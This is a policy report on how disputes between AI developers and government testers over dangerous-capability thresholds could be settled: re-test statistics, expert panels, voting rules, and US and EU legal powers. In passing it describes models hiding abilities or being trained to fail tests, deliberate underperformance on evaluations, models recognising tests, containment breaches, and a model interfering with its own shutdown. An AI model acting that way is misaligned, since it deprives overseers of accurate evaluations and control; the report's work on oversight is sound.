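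This rule raises the risk of a false alarm because either team's test can produce one. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the teams' errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The parties can compensate by setting each team's rate at 2.5%, which raises the number of attempts from 65 to about 78 per team. They also have to limit each team to one set-up on the scored tasks, so the teams experiment on a separate practice set. A team that could try ten set-ups on the scored tasks and report the best would have up to a 40% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

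Kaur supports treating successes and failures differently, with some qualifications. If a procedure would falsely report an ability only 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by up to 100. A failure barely changes the odds if even a capable model would rarely succeed, but in other cases failures can be strong evidence. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. Finding no harmful answers in 520 independent tries would favour the lower rate more strongly than finding one, though even one would favour it, because a model at 1% would be expected to give about five.

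A team's failure to find an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it if the team's methods have reliably found the ability in a positive control, a model known to have it. Suppose the developer's team detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and mistakenly reports it in 10% of models that don't. If this team doesn't find the ability in the disputed model, the odds that the model has it fall ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If the team detected the ability in only 20% of capable models, the same result would barely change the odds.

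As a control for the re-test, the referee could train another model to hide an ability, then ask both teams to find it. If a team missed it, that team's failure to find an ability in the disputed model would be weak evidence that the model is safe. Even a team that found it could miss an ability in the disputed model, which might be better than the control at recognising tests.

### When a success should not count

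One valid success can show that a model has an ability, but the referee has to check that the success is valid. Testing the model on fresh tasks and reading the transcripts should catch most successes that came from leaked answers, broken tasks or cheating. The referee should also try to reproduce the success with the same set-up, in case a software fault caused it.

The developer may object that the government's team created the ability with its extra training. The referee can test this by giving a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model then also succeeds, the training probably supplied most of the ability, and the result is weak evidence about the disputed checkpoint. If it still fails, the objection is much weaker. The training should not include the scored tasks or close copies of them, since a model may learn to solve those without getting better at anything else.

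A model can validly succeed at a task without crossing a threshold that refers to uplift. If a weaker model that is already public can do the same task, the disputed model adds nothing there, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5 in June. Of the cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared, Google DeepMind's refers to uplift and OpenAI's do not. For an uplift threshold, the referee has to run the comparison model on the same tasks and try equally hard to elicit its capabilities. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to show there was no uplift would have a reason to work harder on the older model than on the new one.

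### Gaming the re-test

The simplest tactic is delay, since a developer could take weeks to approve a referee or argue over every task while its training run continued. The parties can make most of these choices before any model is in dispute. They could approve two or three referees each year, keep a pool of tasks ready and set a deadline for each step. A team that missed its deadline would lose the right to submit a result, and the referee would decide using only the other team's result.

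A developer's team could also deliberately fail to bring out the model's full ability. Under the higher-result rule this would gain little, because the government's team could still find the ability. It would matter more if only the developer knew how to get the best from the model, so the developer should have to give the government's team its best-performing set-up. The referee could also ask for the developer's internal scores on similar tasks and investigate any sudden drop in the re-test.

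Freezing the checkpoint stops the developer from changing the disputed model between tests, but the developer can still train the next checkpoint to fail this type of task. That checkpoint might be safer, or it might only have learned to refuse such tasks or hide the ability. It should be tested separately on tasks not used in earlier tests. Testers should also try to restore the ability with a small amount of extra training, because success would show that the developer had not removed it.

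A government official who wanted to stop a company could also cheat, by picking easy tasks or ordering new tests until one gave the desired result. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the latest result always replaced the earlier ones, a developer that could keep demanding re-tests would have the same chance of getting a dangerous model through. The rules should therefore allow one re-test per checkpoint, unless new evidence shows that the re-test was flawed.

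### Cost and time

The main expense is likely to be the dozens of realistic simulated networks the referee needs, which skilled people have to build and nobody can reuse safely once a developer has seen them. Running the model would probably cost less. If two teams each made 65 attempts at 100 million tokens per attempt, they would use 13 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million, this would cost $65,000, or $195,000 if clustering tripled the number of attempts. Practice runs could multiply the bill several times.

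Rare abilities cost much more to rule out. According to Kaur, a tester needs 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time, and almost 3,000 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. At the budget above, 3,000 attempts would cost about $1.5 million per team. Better elicitation is often a cheaper way to find a rare ability, because it can raise a 1% success rate enough for a short test to detect the ability.

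Food traders pay a small fee for a referee, so even small businesses can afford one. A frontier developer could afford the full cost, and charging it would discourage frivolous disputes, but a start-up or a university might accept a wrong finding because it couldn't pay. The public could subsidise smaller developers and charge large ones the full price. Whoever pays, the referee should receive the same amount whatever it finds.

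Attempts can run in parallel, so the scored part of a re-test might take only a day or two, but elicitation is harder to rush. If the teams get a week where the original testers had two months, they may fail to reproduce a real ability, and the short deadline will favour the developer. The parties could let both teams start from the best set-up in the original tests and spend the week improving it.

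This timetable suits tests of a model working alone. A trial of whether an AI helps novices do better in a laboratory needs new participants, supervision and safety approval, and could take months. If a biology dispute depended on such a trial, the developer and the government tester would probably have to rely on a review of the existing evidence, as in the EU's second expert opinion, and on new tests of the parts that don't require human participants.

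## Joint evaluation panels

A re-test can settle what a model scored, but the developer and the government tester may still disagree about whether those scores show that the model has crossed the threshold. If neither side trusts the other to judge this, they can refer the question to a panel of experts. As of December 2026, no such panel appears to exist in AI, though a few existing bodies do parts of the job.

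### When both sides accept the scores

A joint evaluation from July 2026 shows how one set of scores can support two findings. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results a week after its release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used two cyber tests. In the first, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The second, TLO, is AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, run with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

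| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable models |
| Average step reached in the 32-step TLO attack | 17 | 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models |
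| Complete TLO attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most capable models |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier, but that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. It would not have crossed a threshold that required matching the frontier. The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose requires only a completion rate distinguishable from zero, so one success in ten would be enough to cross it.

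A threshold covering models that "can attack a company's network without human help" would be harder to apply. The developer could point out that TLO has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route in that its designers deliberately included. The government could reply that many small companies are hardly better defended. Both would accept the scores but disagree about whether they meet the threshold, so a panel should decide.

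Two governments, rather than a government and a developer, jointly evaluated Kimi K3. Their institutes published a single set of scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether they disagreed or how they would have settled a disagreement. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. Still, the two institutes agreed on a finding within a week of the model's release.

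### Choosing the members

To appoint a panel of five, each side usually chooses two members, and those four choose a chair. If they can't agree within a few days, an outside body such as a national science academy could choose one. As with referee laboratories, it would be better to appoint the panel before any model is in dispute.

Experts seem to favour mixed bodies for setting thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

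| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| State actors should check | 0.89 |
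| AI companies should check | 0.79 |

The survey answers suggest that a panel would have more support than a ruling by either side alone, but the survey had no question about who should decide when two of these checkers disagree. The answers also date from autumn 2024, before most of the events that have made that question urgent, and most of the people invited came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts.

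The same experts worried about conflicts of interest. They gave an average rating of 1.54, the second highest in the survey, to the statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set. These conflicts are hard to avoid because the field is small. Many of the people who can interpret tests of a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or need its permission to study its models. Others have worked for the government tester.

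*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the rules for the EU's own expert panel, is a reasonable starting point. During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including through close family, and the European Commission publishes the declarations. But the rules set no waiting period for someone who has just left an AI provider.

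A panel that judges a single company's model needs a stricter conflict-of-interest rule, such as a two-year gap since any paid work for either party. That would exclude many of the best-informed candidates. One way to compensate is to appoint statisticians, biologists and network security specialists with no ties to AI companies, since the disputed step often concerns laboratories or networks rather than the model. Engineers from both parties could answer the panel's questions but not vote.

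### Advice or a binding decision

An advisory panel is easier to set up, because the government keeps legal responsibility for the decision. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then decides for itself. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, found that the FDA went against about 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. The agency usually followed the advice, but it could still decide against a company after a committee had voted in the company's favor.

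The FDA has legal power over drugs whatever its committees recommend. Outside evaluators of AI models rarely have such power behind them, and companies' public responses to their findings are inconsistent. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covered 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and other evaluators. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company gave no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard it attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

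These figures probably understate how much companies do, since a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. But an outsider could not tell that company from one that did nothing. An advisory panel therefore needs a rule that requires both the developer and the government to reply in writing by a set date, and to give reasons if they reject the panel's conclusion.

A binding panel avoids this problem but needs a law or contract behind it and a narrower question. It needs to decide whether, given the agreed scores, the checkpoint meets the threshold as written. If asked whether the model is safe, members would be tempted to replace the threshold with their own opinions. Members who consider the present risk low, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's models, or who think the threshold is badly defined can say so in a separate recommendation.

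### Access, reasons and deadlines

Outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. A dispute panel can be more specific about the access it needs because it starts from a finished re-test. Its members need the transcripts, the settings, the wording of the threshold and the right to order a few extra runs. They should all see the same material.

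The panel should give written reasons, in two versions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends giving the full report, including confidential material, to the company and to the body that oversees the evaluators, and giving the public a structured statement of the scope, the result and its limitations.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about what goes into the public version and delay its publication. Some agreements also contain an exit clause that lets the developer withhold an adverse finding from the public and disclose only that a review took place. METR, by contrast, published its *Frontier Risk Report* without needing approval from the four companies that had given it confidential information, though it did not mark every place where it had removed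 context. A dispute panel could follow METR's approach but mark every omission. The parties could ask it to remove particular secrets but could not block the finding.

Members who disagree should publish their reasons too. A dissent is most useful if it identifies the step in the reasoning that the member rejects, such as the assumption that TLO resembles a real company's network. If panels repeatedly disagree about the same step, whoever wrote the threshold will know which words to change.

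Two weeks should be enough for a panel that mostly reads existing evidence. If training continues during the review, taking longer would risk ruling on an outdated checkpoint.

### How the voting rule shifts the errors

Suppose a panel has five members who vote independently. If the model has crossed the threshold, each has an 80% chance of recognising it. If it has not, each has a 20% chance of wrongly voting that it has. The chance that exactly *k* members vote "crossed" is

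C(5, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(5 − *k*)

Here *q* is 0.8 for a model that has crossed the threshold and 0.2 for one that has not, and C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the five members. A majority rule misses a real crossing when two or fewer members vote for it, and the chances of zero, one and two votes add up to about 6%.

| Votes needed to find a crossing | Missed crossings | False alarms |
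|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 67% |
| Any two of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| Majority (three of five) | 6% | 6% |
| Unanimity (five of five) | 67% | 0.03% |

In this example, requiring a unanimous vote to find a model dangerous would let two-thirds of dangerous models through. The rule has to state which conclusion needs the votes, because if the panel must be unanimous to *clear* a model, a single member can stop the training, and the errors are those in the top row.

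The best rule depends on how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. Moving from a majority to "any two" cuts missed crossings by 5.12 percentage points and adds 20.48 points of false alarms, four times as many. If the odds before the vote were even that the model had crossed the threshold, "any two" is better than a majority when a missed crossing is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. By the same calculation, one vote should be enough when it is more than 64 times as bad. Unanimity would make sense only if a false alarm were more than 64 times as bad as a missed crossing, which is hard to believe of a dangerous capability.

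Real panel members don't vote independently, because they read the same transcripts and may have trained in the same few places. Suppose that in half of all disputes the five members share one judgment, which is wrong 20% of the time. The "any two" rule would then miss about 10% of crossings instead of 0.7%, and a majority rule would miss about 13%. Choosing members from different fields could therefore prevent more missed crossings than changing the voting rule.

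### Three forms of panel

The parties could fill the panel with their own staff, say two from each side, and add a neutral chair. The staff would already know the model and the tests and could start the next day. But they may vote the way their employers want. Under majority rule, the chair would then decide alone, with a 20% chance of error in the example instead of 6%. Other rules would be worse. Under unanimity, the developer's staff could block every finding of a crossing, and under "any two" the government's staff could produce one whenever they liked.

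A standing independent panel doesn't have this problem. Developers can also learn from its past decisions how it will interpret a phrase like "significant help". But a standing panel takes longer to create, its members usually have other jobs, and whoever appoints and pays them may gain influence over them. If the panel gets its evidence only through the government, it may hear only one side.

The fastest option is a single expert whose decision binds both parties. Commercial contracts often use one for narrow questions such as the value of a business. An expert could read the file in days and would cost little, but there would be no other panelists to outvote a mistake. Both parties would also have strong reasons to fight over the choice of expert. The expert might come under great pressure if a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars depended on the answer.

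| Form | Suits | Likely failure | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' staff and a neutral chair | Urgent disputes about technical details | Staff vote for their employers | The staff advise and only the chair votes |
| Standing independent panel | Recurring questions about what a threshold means | Delay, conflicts of interest and dependence on the government | A pool of members approved in advance, with direct access to the evidence |
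| Single binding expert | One narrow question with an agreed record | One person's error becomes final | A short review limited to obvious mistakes |

For most threshold disputes, a five-member panel drawn from a standing pool looks like the best of these options. Staff from both parties would be present to explain the tests. A single expert would be enough for smaller questions, such as whether a model's success on a particular task counted as cheating.

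### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act established a standing scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to support enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Free Trade Association. According to the European Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

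Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its enforcement powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks start when it has that information.

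The panel decides when to issue an alert but not what happens next, and it cannot demand evidence from a developer. The rapporteur, the member leading a task, needs the support of a third of the panel to ask for documents, and the AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, may see any documents provided. Most members voting on an alert would therefore have to rely on their colleagues' account of confidential evidence. A five-person dispute panel could avoid this by giving every member access.

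The panel started late. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for a year, until the AI Office gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 1, 2026, ten months into that year.

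Since then the panel has mostly advised. It held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case of a model breaching containment and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's first in-person meeting, on November 23, when members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons and other subjects. The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts by early December.

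### Auditors and a committee in the United States

The United States has chosen to have AI companies hire their own auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to strengthen its internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

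Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports only that he was considering a ten-person board.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

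The administration has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force negotiated the December dates. It's unclear whether this is the body Trump had in mind in September or whether a separate committee will follow.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The auditors could provide that scrutiny, but under the accord their job is to check a company's controls, not to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the developer chooses them. A government tester would have little reason to accept them as neutral judges. They could still help a panel by confirming that the developer had run the tests it reported and handed over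 all the results.

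## Who decides under national law and how a developer can challenge it

A panel or an auditor can stop a training run only if a law or contract gives its finding that effect. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to halt training when a tester finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold. To stop a run, governments would have to use powers they created for other purposes. These powers differ in whose finding counts and how a developer can contest it.

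| System | Whose finding binds | What the developer can do | Who hears the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on advanced AI | The NSA director decides which models are "covered", but the label restricts nobody | Decline to share the model | Nobody |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department's | Apply for a licence, appeal within the department or sue on narrow grounds | An under secretary of commerce, or a federal court |
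| State laws in California and New York | The developer's own | Defend itself if the state sues over a false statement or a broken duty | A court |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's | Respond to the Commission, offer commitments or ask for annulment | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| UK | The developer's own, since AISI only advises | Publish its disagreement | Nobody |

### An executive order with no appeal

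Under President Trump's June 2 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, the NSA director must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, before designating a "covered frontier model", but does not need their agreement. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The text in the Federal Register provides no way to contest the answer.

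The order also includes a standard clause stating that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the director skipped the consultation, for example, a developer could not sue over it. A court would probably refuse to review the label anyway, because American courts generally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and this one has almost none. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to require a licence for developing or releasing them.

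A developer that disagrees with the label can therefore withhold its model. That is a good remedy only if the government has no other way to act, but the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress might consider the order and the Fable 5 suspension together. It also pointed out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, so a developer would have no definition to cite in a dispute.

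### Challenging an export-control order

Export controls can restrict a model immediately, and they leave a company few ways to contest the evidence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence before sharing a technology with foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June. The company can apply for the licence, but the department that imposed the restriction also decides whether to grant it.

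The company can also appeal to the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, normally within 45 days. By appealing, Anthropic would have been asking Jeffrey Kessler, who held that post in June, to overrule his superior, Howard Lutnick.

Judges could also do little to review the evidence behind a decision. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks support in the record, but the 2018 export law exempts the department's export decisions from this review. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, for example by infringing the company's right to free speech, or that the department plainly exceeded its legal powers.

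Claims that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeed. In 2022 a US federal appeals court refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had linked to forced labour. The company had not shown that the department had likely broken a clear limit in the law.

Anthropic might have had a better argument that it was not exporting Fable 5, because customers use the model over the internet and never receive a copy. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the department had said that providing computing capacity online was not in itself an export. But a judge could have ruled either way on this argument without considering how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak was. The parties settled, so no court decided what counts as an export or how dangerous the jailbreak was.

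### Four proposals in Congress

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to replace this improvised arrangement, but none appears to have become law by early December.

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists cosponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23. In the Senate, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, known as the Secure AI Act. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating another bill. They had not published its text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described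 its terms in September.

| Proposal | What lets the government act | Who decides | Where the developer can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | A hearing in the department, then a federal trial court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside structured testing | The homeland security secretary | The same secretary, and a federal appeals court in Washington |
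| Warner's Secure AI Act | The planned release of a covered model | The developer, after NSA testing and advice | The bill provides no procedure |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | A judgment that a model is unsafe to release | The government, with details unsettled | Federal court |

Of the four, only the FRONTIER Act explicitly lets the government suspend a model's development. The procedure would run as follows:

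1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. Within 10 days of receiving the order, the developer can ask for an expedited hearing. The secretary has to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
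3. The secretary decides within 30 days of the request. The provisional order ends seven days after that decision or 45 days after the developer received the order, whichever comes first, unless a final order has replaced it.
4. A final order needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal trial court in Washington and then in the appeals court there.

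A developer that asked for a hearing on day 2 would have a decision by day 32, and the provisional order would end by day 39 unless the secretary had made it final. If the developer waited until day 10, the decision might come on day 40 and the order could last the full 45 days. During this period, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a company might have to stop training for more than six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. The secretary could not then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

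The right to the evidence would be a large improvement on Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic. The bill's hearing provision has no exception for classified material, though the government would probably seek one. One drawback is that the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, would judge the secretary's own order. The hearing provision also doesn't define "adequate evidence", so it is unclear whether the secretary would have to show that the danger was more likely than not.

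### Why a crossed threshold might not be enough

The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to find a danger and not only a capability, so it would not create a conditional halt. The danger would have to be "present or impending" and pose a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer could accept that its model had crossed a capability threshold and still contest the order by arguing that the risk was low or distant. METR drew the same distinction between capability and risk in its review of Anthropic's models.

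The bill would also revive the June argument about comparisons with weaker models. For weapons, it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that help from any model on the market is publicly available. But the bill separately excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from rival chatbots should not count in the developer's favour. A judge might have to decide which baseline applies.

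A bigger weakness is that the power applies only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That would leave out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The department could raise the figure by regulation but could not lower it, so the gap in coverage would grow as training became more efficient. A developer with a dangerous model could win its challenge by showing that training took no more than 10^26 operations, whatever the tests had found.

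Where the power did apply, an order would normally cover any version the developer made by modifying the model, including by further training, and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape the order by moving to the next checkpoint. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

The largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", an outside body that assesses whether a company's safeguards and risk management are adequate. Unlike the auditors under the September accord, it would need a government licence and would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, but its finding alone would not stop the model.

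Another provision would make the bill's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way. This provision might have helped Anthropic in June, if its models had used enough computing power to qualify. The administration could have replied that it had a different reason, such as the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, and a court would then have had to determine the real reason.

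### Shutdowns, advice and a stalled Senate bill

Lieu's bill has shorter deadlines. A company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could therefore expect an outcome within a week, although the secretary would be reviewing their own decision. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify how closely the judges should examine the secretary's evidence.

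This procedure would seldom apply to a disputed capability test. The secretary can act only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. A government tester's discovery that a model could break into a company's network would not qualify. AISI's July tests would be harder to classify, because Mythos 5 was taking a structured test but attacked people outside it. The bill also covers only companies that offer their technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shutdown measures it lists all apply to models in use and do not include halting training.

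Warner's bill takes the opposite approach by making testing compulsory and compliance voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The bill defines these models by what they can do, or could do after modification, so it avoids missing efficient models that fall below a computing limit. A new board at NIST would choose the tests.

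But the NSA could only offer guidance, and the developer could release the model even if the NSA thought it dangerous. The law firm notes that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over test results and does not say what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. A developer would be fined at least $100,000 a day for refusing access, but not for ignoring the NSA's advice. A Republican objection later blocked an AI safety bill from Warner on the Senate floor (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

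The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would go further and let the government block a release, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Its negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least at the start, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts it on the secretary.

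*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said that the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. He has also said that he wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The phrase could mean federal judges, who would probably review someone else's decision, or independent experts who assess models and might make the decision themselves.

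Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published a competing set of principles in October. Under them, NIST would set the standards, and both the government and outside organisations would test models continuously. Having two kinds of testers would make conflicting findings more likely, but the framework does not yet include a rule for deciding whose findings prevail or a means of enforcement.

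### Can a state overrule the developer?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not let any state official replace a developer's finding with another. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use, and must report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

A lawsuit could still bring a finding before a court indirectly. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a finding that a model had not crossed a threshold might be such a statement. However, the law excuses a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer could usually rely on this defence when two competent testers honestly disagree. The state would have a better case if the developer had hidden unfavourable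 results or skipped a test that its framework required.

New York came closer to giving the state a say. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer had judged it acceptable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

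Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft of their federal proposal in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In a passage about transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related. None of these duties would by itself let a state overrule a finding. The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, so the question might soon be entirely federal.

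### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest existing power to overrule a developer's finding. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but if the European Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model keeps the label and the duties. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

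This is close to a formal procedure for disputing a threshold finding, and the developer has to make the case. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment and must give new, detailed and objective reasons. Six months is a long time in AI development, but the designation allows training to continue while adding duties such as testing the model and reducing its risks.

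Articles 92 to 94 cover what happens if the Commission believes that a model is dangerous:

- **Article 92** lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- **Article 93** lets the Commission require safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
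- **Article 94** gives developers procedural rights borrowed from EU product safety law. The Commission has to state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

A developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93 of the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing measures, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The June dispute in the United States ended with a similar agreement, but no legal framework governed it.

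A developer that still disagrees has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. On complex technical questions, the judges normally check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusion, rather than making their own assessment. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

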